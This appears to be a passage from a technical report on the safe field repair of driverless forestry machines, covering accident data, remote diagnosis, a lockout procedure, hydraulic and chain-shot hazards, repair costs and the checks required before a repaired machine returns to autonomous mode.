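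Shaffer and Milburn (1999), in *Injuries on feller-buncher/grapple skidder logging operations in the southeastern United States*, ranked maintenance and repair as the most hazardous job at fully mechanised firms. Their sample came from 1997 claims at three insurers and may overlap with Milburn's, so it adds little independent evidence. The study also covers machines that fell trees and drag them out whole, not harvesters and forwarders.

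Nordic evidence also suggests that field maintenance has a high accident risk, but it is older or less complete. Axelsson reports in *The Mechanization of Logging Operations in Sweden* that studies in the 1970s found a higher accident rate for machine maintenance in the field than for chainsaw work. Between 1970 and 1990, the overall accident rate for Swedish machine operators fell from 58 to 17 per million working hours, partly because machines became more reliable and got slip-proof surfaces. Häggström and Bligård think service and repair are probably still the most accident-prone part of mechanised logging, but they rely partly on a 1984 study and warn that small contractors often don't report accidents.

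Häggström and Bligård also reviewed 18 months of accident and incident reports from the forest company SCA, interviewed 15 operators and observed ten machines. Falls were the most common accident outside the cab. Window cleaning was one of the more common reasons operators climbed around the machine, and they often stepped on a wheel or track because fetching the ladder took longer than the job. A driverless machine has camera lenses and scanners to clean, though it may have no windows. Placing these where a technician can reach them from the ground would remove much of the need to climb.

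Automation could also make accident statistics misleading. It removes many fairly safe hours in the cab but leaves the repair work, so accidents per hour worked could rise even as fewer people get hurt.

### What remote diagnosis can settle

Before anyone sets out, the supervisor can use the machine's data to narrow down the fault. The table gives typical cases.

| Sign of trouble | What the supervisor can settle remotely | What needs a person at the machine |
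|---|---|---|
| Pressure in a crane cylinder collapses | Which cylinder it is, and that the pump has stopped | Which hose or fitting has failed, and whether it has damaged anything else |
| The camera picture is blurred | Whether the computer still receives new pictures | Whether the cause is mud, water behind the glass or a cracked lens |
| The crane misses logs to the same side | How large the offset is and when it began | Whether the camera mount, the crane or both have moved |
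| The feed rollers stop under load | Whether the motor still gets pressure | What is jammed, and whether it will spring out when someone frees it |
| The control program freezes | Whether a restart cures it | Whether a loose connector or a damp computer caused it |

Remote diagnosis works best for software, settings and electrical faults that the control system monitors. It works less well for hydraulics because different faults can produce the same readings, as Nurmi and Mattila's boom tests showed. Telling them apart may require moving the crane, which a supervisor cannot always do safely.

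Even an uncertain diagnosis is useful if it helps the technician pack the right parts. For a leaking crane, that could mean taking both a seal kit and a valve. The technician also needs the machine's position, the best way in from the road, and a picture showing how it stands and what it is holding.

### The repair procedure

ISO 11850 does not cover repairs by professional mechanics, and no published procedure appears to exist for repairing an autonomous forestry machine in the field. The sequence below extends the lockout steps for manned machines in *Logger Injured During Processor Head Repair*, an American safety alert from Southern Loggin' Times. Lockout means cutting off a machine's energy supply and locking it off so that nobody can reconnect it by mistake.

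1. **Confirm standstill before approaching.** The technician waits outside the danger zone until the supervisor reports that the machine has stopped and a light on the machine shows that it will not move by itself. A frozen camera picture does not count as confirmation. If the crane still works and the ground is clear, the supervisor has it lowered now.
2. **Take control away from the supervisor.** The technician turns a key on the outside of the machine and removes it. The switch must physically block remote commands and autonomous mode, because a software message may fail. The supervisor's screen shows who has control, and the two confirm it by voice.
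3. **Switch off and lock.** The technician applies the parking brake, stops the engine, disconnects the power that can start or move the machine, and fits a personal padlock and tag. Both people then try to start the machine, one at its controls and the other from the console, while the technician stands clear.
4. **Support raised parts.** Anything that could not go down to the ground gets a stand, a block or a lock on its cylinder.
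5. **Release the hydraulic pressure.** The technician opens the relief valves, empties the accumulators and checks a gauge at the part that needs repair.
6. **Repair the fault** and look for what caused it.
7. **Test from outside the danger zone.** The technician removes the tools and supports, refits the guards and unlocks the machine. The first movements are slow, under local control, with a stop button in the technician's hand.
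8. **Return control.** The technician checks that nobody is near the machine, turns the key back and leaves the danger zone. The supervisor has to accept control before any remote command works, and accepting it must not start the machine.

Whoever repairs the machine has to support the crane before releasing the hydraulic pressure, because the oil may be all that holds it up. The details vary between models, and Häggström and Bligård warn that one general instruction for every machine can be dangerous, so the manufacturer should adapt the sequence to each model and mark the valves and support points on the machine.

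### Stored pressure, unexpected start-up and chain shot

A machine that is safe for bystanders can still be dangerous for a mechanic. The oil that holds up the crane after a fault stays under pressure. At 12 MPa, a piston 10 cm across pushes with a force of nearly 10 tonnes, even with the engine off. If the mechanic loosens the wrong fitting, the boom can drop and a jet of oil can pierce the skin.

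Raised parts can also move without anyone touching them. Häggström and Bligård describe operators who change the saw chain with the harvester head hanging from the crane to avoid bending over it in wet snow. The crane sinks slowly during the job and can trap an operator who takes too long. Setting the head on the ground removes this danger, but some heads can tip forward, so the technician still has to secure it.

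The locks are there to prevent unexpected start-up. In the accident behind the American alert, a logger in the Lake States region had left the engine idling to warm up and reached into the head to fit a bolt. The arms closed, pulled the logger in and kept their grip while the feed rollers turned against the logger's body. The logger lost consciousness, but a co-worker opened the arms and shut down the machine. The investigators could not establish why the arms had closed, but lockout would have prevented the accident whatever the cause.

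Axelsson reports serious risks from people accidentally triggering photoelectric cells and switches during maintenance. An autonomous machine has more sensors that a hand or a cleaning cloth could trigger. It may also resume work when a lost signal returns, or restart a program after a computer reboots. The person detector offers little protection because a mechanic lying under the frame may be outside its view.

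Chain shot is mainly a danger while the saw is running, because a piece breaks off when the loose end of a broken chain whips round. At an assumed speed of 150 m/s, the piece would travel 50 m in a third of a second. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Introduction to mobile plant* lists chain shot among the ways objects can hit people on the ground. Pieces tend to fly in line with the saw bar, so the first test after a chain change requires both distance from the saw and an empty area in line with the bar. The technician should replace a damaged chain instead of patching it, and never test the saw with a guard missing.

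### Two people in command and one person alone

On a manned machine, the person who removes the key is often the driver. An autonomous machine can have a technician beside it and a remote supervisor, each with a good reason to move it. The supervisor may see an idle forwarder and try to restart it while the technician is changing a hose. This is more likely after a shift change, because the new supervisor may not know that anyone is there. Removing the key prevents a restart only if no console, including the manufacturer's service computer, can override it.

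However, giving the technician sole control means that a remote supervisor cannot operate the machine after a lockout to rescue them, as the co-worker did for the logger in the American accident. Restoring remote control during a repair would bring back the original danger. The supervisor can only call for help, so the technician should not work alone on jobs that involve reaching into a harvester head, working beneath a raised crane or freeing a stuck machine.

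For simpler jobs, the two can agree on a time for the next call and on what happens if it does not come. According to OSHwiki, an online encyclopaedia on workplace safety, devices with satellite positioning can track lone workers and raise an alarm after an accident or a period of inactivity. Satellite positioning only determines the device's location, so where there is no phone coverage, the device also needs a satellite messenger or a local radio to send the alarm.

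The machine's own radio may be the best connection on the site, and disconnecting the main battery would switch it off. A small separate battery could keep the radio and one camera running without being able to power the valves or the starter. The supervisor should have directions for an ambulance ready before the repair starts, since a satellite position in a clear-cut does not show which forest road is open.

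### What a ten-minute repair costs

The next table compares a ten-minute repair on a manned forwarder with the same repair on one whose technician is an hour's drive away. All the times are assumed for illustration.

| Step | Operator on board, minutes | Technician an hour away, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose the fault | 2 | 5 |
| Drive to the site | 0 | 60 |
| Walk to the machine | 0 | 10 |
| Lock, support and release pressure | 5 | 5 |
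| Repair | 10 | 10 |
| Test and restart | 3 | 5 |
| **Total standstill** | **20** | **95** |

The forwarder stands still almost five times as long. With the walk and drive back, the technician spends 160 minutes on the job. If the technician brought the wrong part, another round trip would add 140 minutes to the standstill.

Suppose one supervisor watches three forwarders during an eight-hour shift. Each forwarder then needs 160 minutes of supervision instead of 480 minutes of driving, which saves 320 minutes of labour. The visits reduce this saving.

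| Technician visits per forwarder | Technician time per shift | Labour still saved per shift | Extra standstill per shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 minutes | 320 minutes | 0 minutes |
| One every five shifts | 32 minutes | 288 minutes | 15 minutes |
| One every shift | 160 minutes | 160 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Two every shift | 320 minutes | 0 minutes | 150 minutes |

One visit a week is therefore manageable. Holzleitner et al. (2011), in *Utilization Rates and Cost Factors in Timber Harvesting*, recorded an average of 2,042 productive hours a year for harvesters, mostly in Austria. With an extra 75 minutes of standstill a week, such a machine would lose about 3% of those hours over 50 weeks. One visit every shift would halve the labour saving, and two would eliminate it.

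The Swedish forwarder data used in the remote-control simulations contain about six stoppages in an eight-hour shift. If one in six needed a person at the machine, someone would have to visit it about once per shift. The data do not show how many would, so a contractor should measure this share before deciding that a driverless forwarder saves labour.

The contractor can also shorten the trip. If a person drives the harvester while the forwarder works by itself, that person could do simple repairs on both. If the machines were a ten-minute walk apart, the forwarder would stand still for 35 minutes instead of 95, but the harvester would stop for 40. A technician stationed at the landing would be just as quick, but would use 480 minutes of labour per shift, half of the 960 minutes that three forwarders save. Stationing a technician there makes sense only if several machines work close together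 or the technician has other work at the landing.

Milburn recommends maintaining and repairing machines in a workshop instead of in the field to reduce injuries. This is sound advice for planned work, such as replacing a worn seal before it fails. It is harder to follow when a 20-tonne forwarder has stopped 500 m from the road, because somebody may have to repair it there enough to drive it out.

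### The decision to restart

The technician and the supervisor should both have to approve a repaired machine before it returns to autonomous mode, and neither should be able to give the other's approval. The technician confirms that the repair is finished, the guards are back in place and nobody is in the danger zone. The supervisor confirms that the route, weather and radio link are within the operating limits, then orders the start.

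If the repair involved the brakes, the stop valves or the person detector, the technician also needs to run a test that the manufacturer has approved for that safety function. Fitting a different model of camera counts as a modification because it may change what the machine can detect, so the manufacturer has to assess it before anyone restarts the machine.

The table suggests what to check after common repairs. A baseline is the record of normal behaviour against which the software compares new readings.

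| Repair | Check or recalibrate | New baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Crane hose of the same type | Leaks, trapped air and slow crane movements | Usually not |
| Lift cylinder seal | Pressure sensors, and how far the boom sinks in ten seconds | Only if normal readings have changed for a known reason |
| Camera or laser scanner | Alignment with the machine and crane, then detection of a dummy at marked positions | Yes, for measurements that use the new sensor |
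| Crane joint sensor | Zero point and full range, against the measured position of the boom tip | Yes, for the crane's position error |
| Tyres or tracks | Wheel size in the computer, and ground speed | Yes, for wheel slip and vibration |
| Recovery from a bog or a rollover | Frame, brakes, crane, tilt sensor and every sensor mount | Not until an inspection has ruled out hidden damage |

A camera misaligned by 3 degrees shifts the estimated position of a log 4 m away by 21 cm, about the size of the average sideways offset in the AORO trial. At 30 m, the same error shifts a person's estimated position by 1.6 m. The technician should therefore check the camera against targets at several distances, even if the picture looks sharp.

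A new baseline can also hide a bad repair. Suppose the boom of a new forwarder sinks 1 cm in ten seconds, and the alarm limit is 5 cm. A worn seal lets it sink 7 cm, and a technician replaces the seal. If the boom then sinks 1 cm again, the old baseline still applies. If it sinks 3 cm, the alarm will not sound, but the new seal may be badly fitted or there may be a second leak, and saving 3 cm as the new baseline would hide the fault. The technician should look for the cause first, and a control engineer should approve any new baseline.

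To compare readings from before and after the repair fairly, the technician can repeat a fixed set of movements with warm oil, first with an empty grapple and then with a known weight. The software should keep the earlier readings and the original reference. If the new readings differ for a reason the technician can explain and accept, such as a new pump with a different flow, the engineer can create a new baseline from more recordings of normal work. Until that baseline is ready, the machine should run more slowly or with someone watching it, and its existing safety limits should still apply.

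A short trial run can reveal an obvious mistake but not a rare one. A machine that completes 20 successful grabs in a row could still fail on up to about 14% of grabs. The supervisor should therefore watch the repaired function more closely for the first few shifts, and the technician's notes should stay visible on the console so that the next supervisor knows what to look for.
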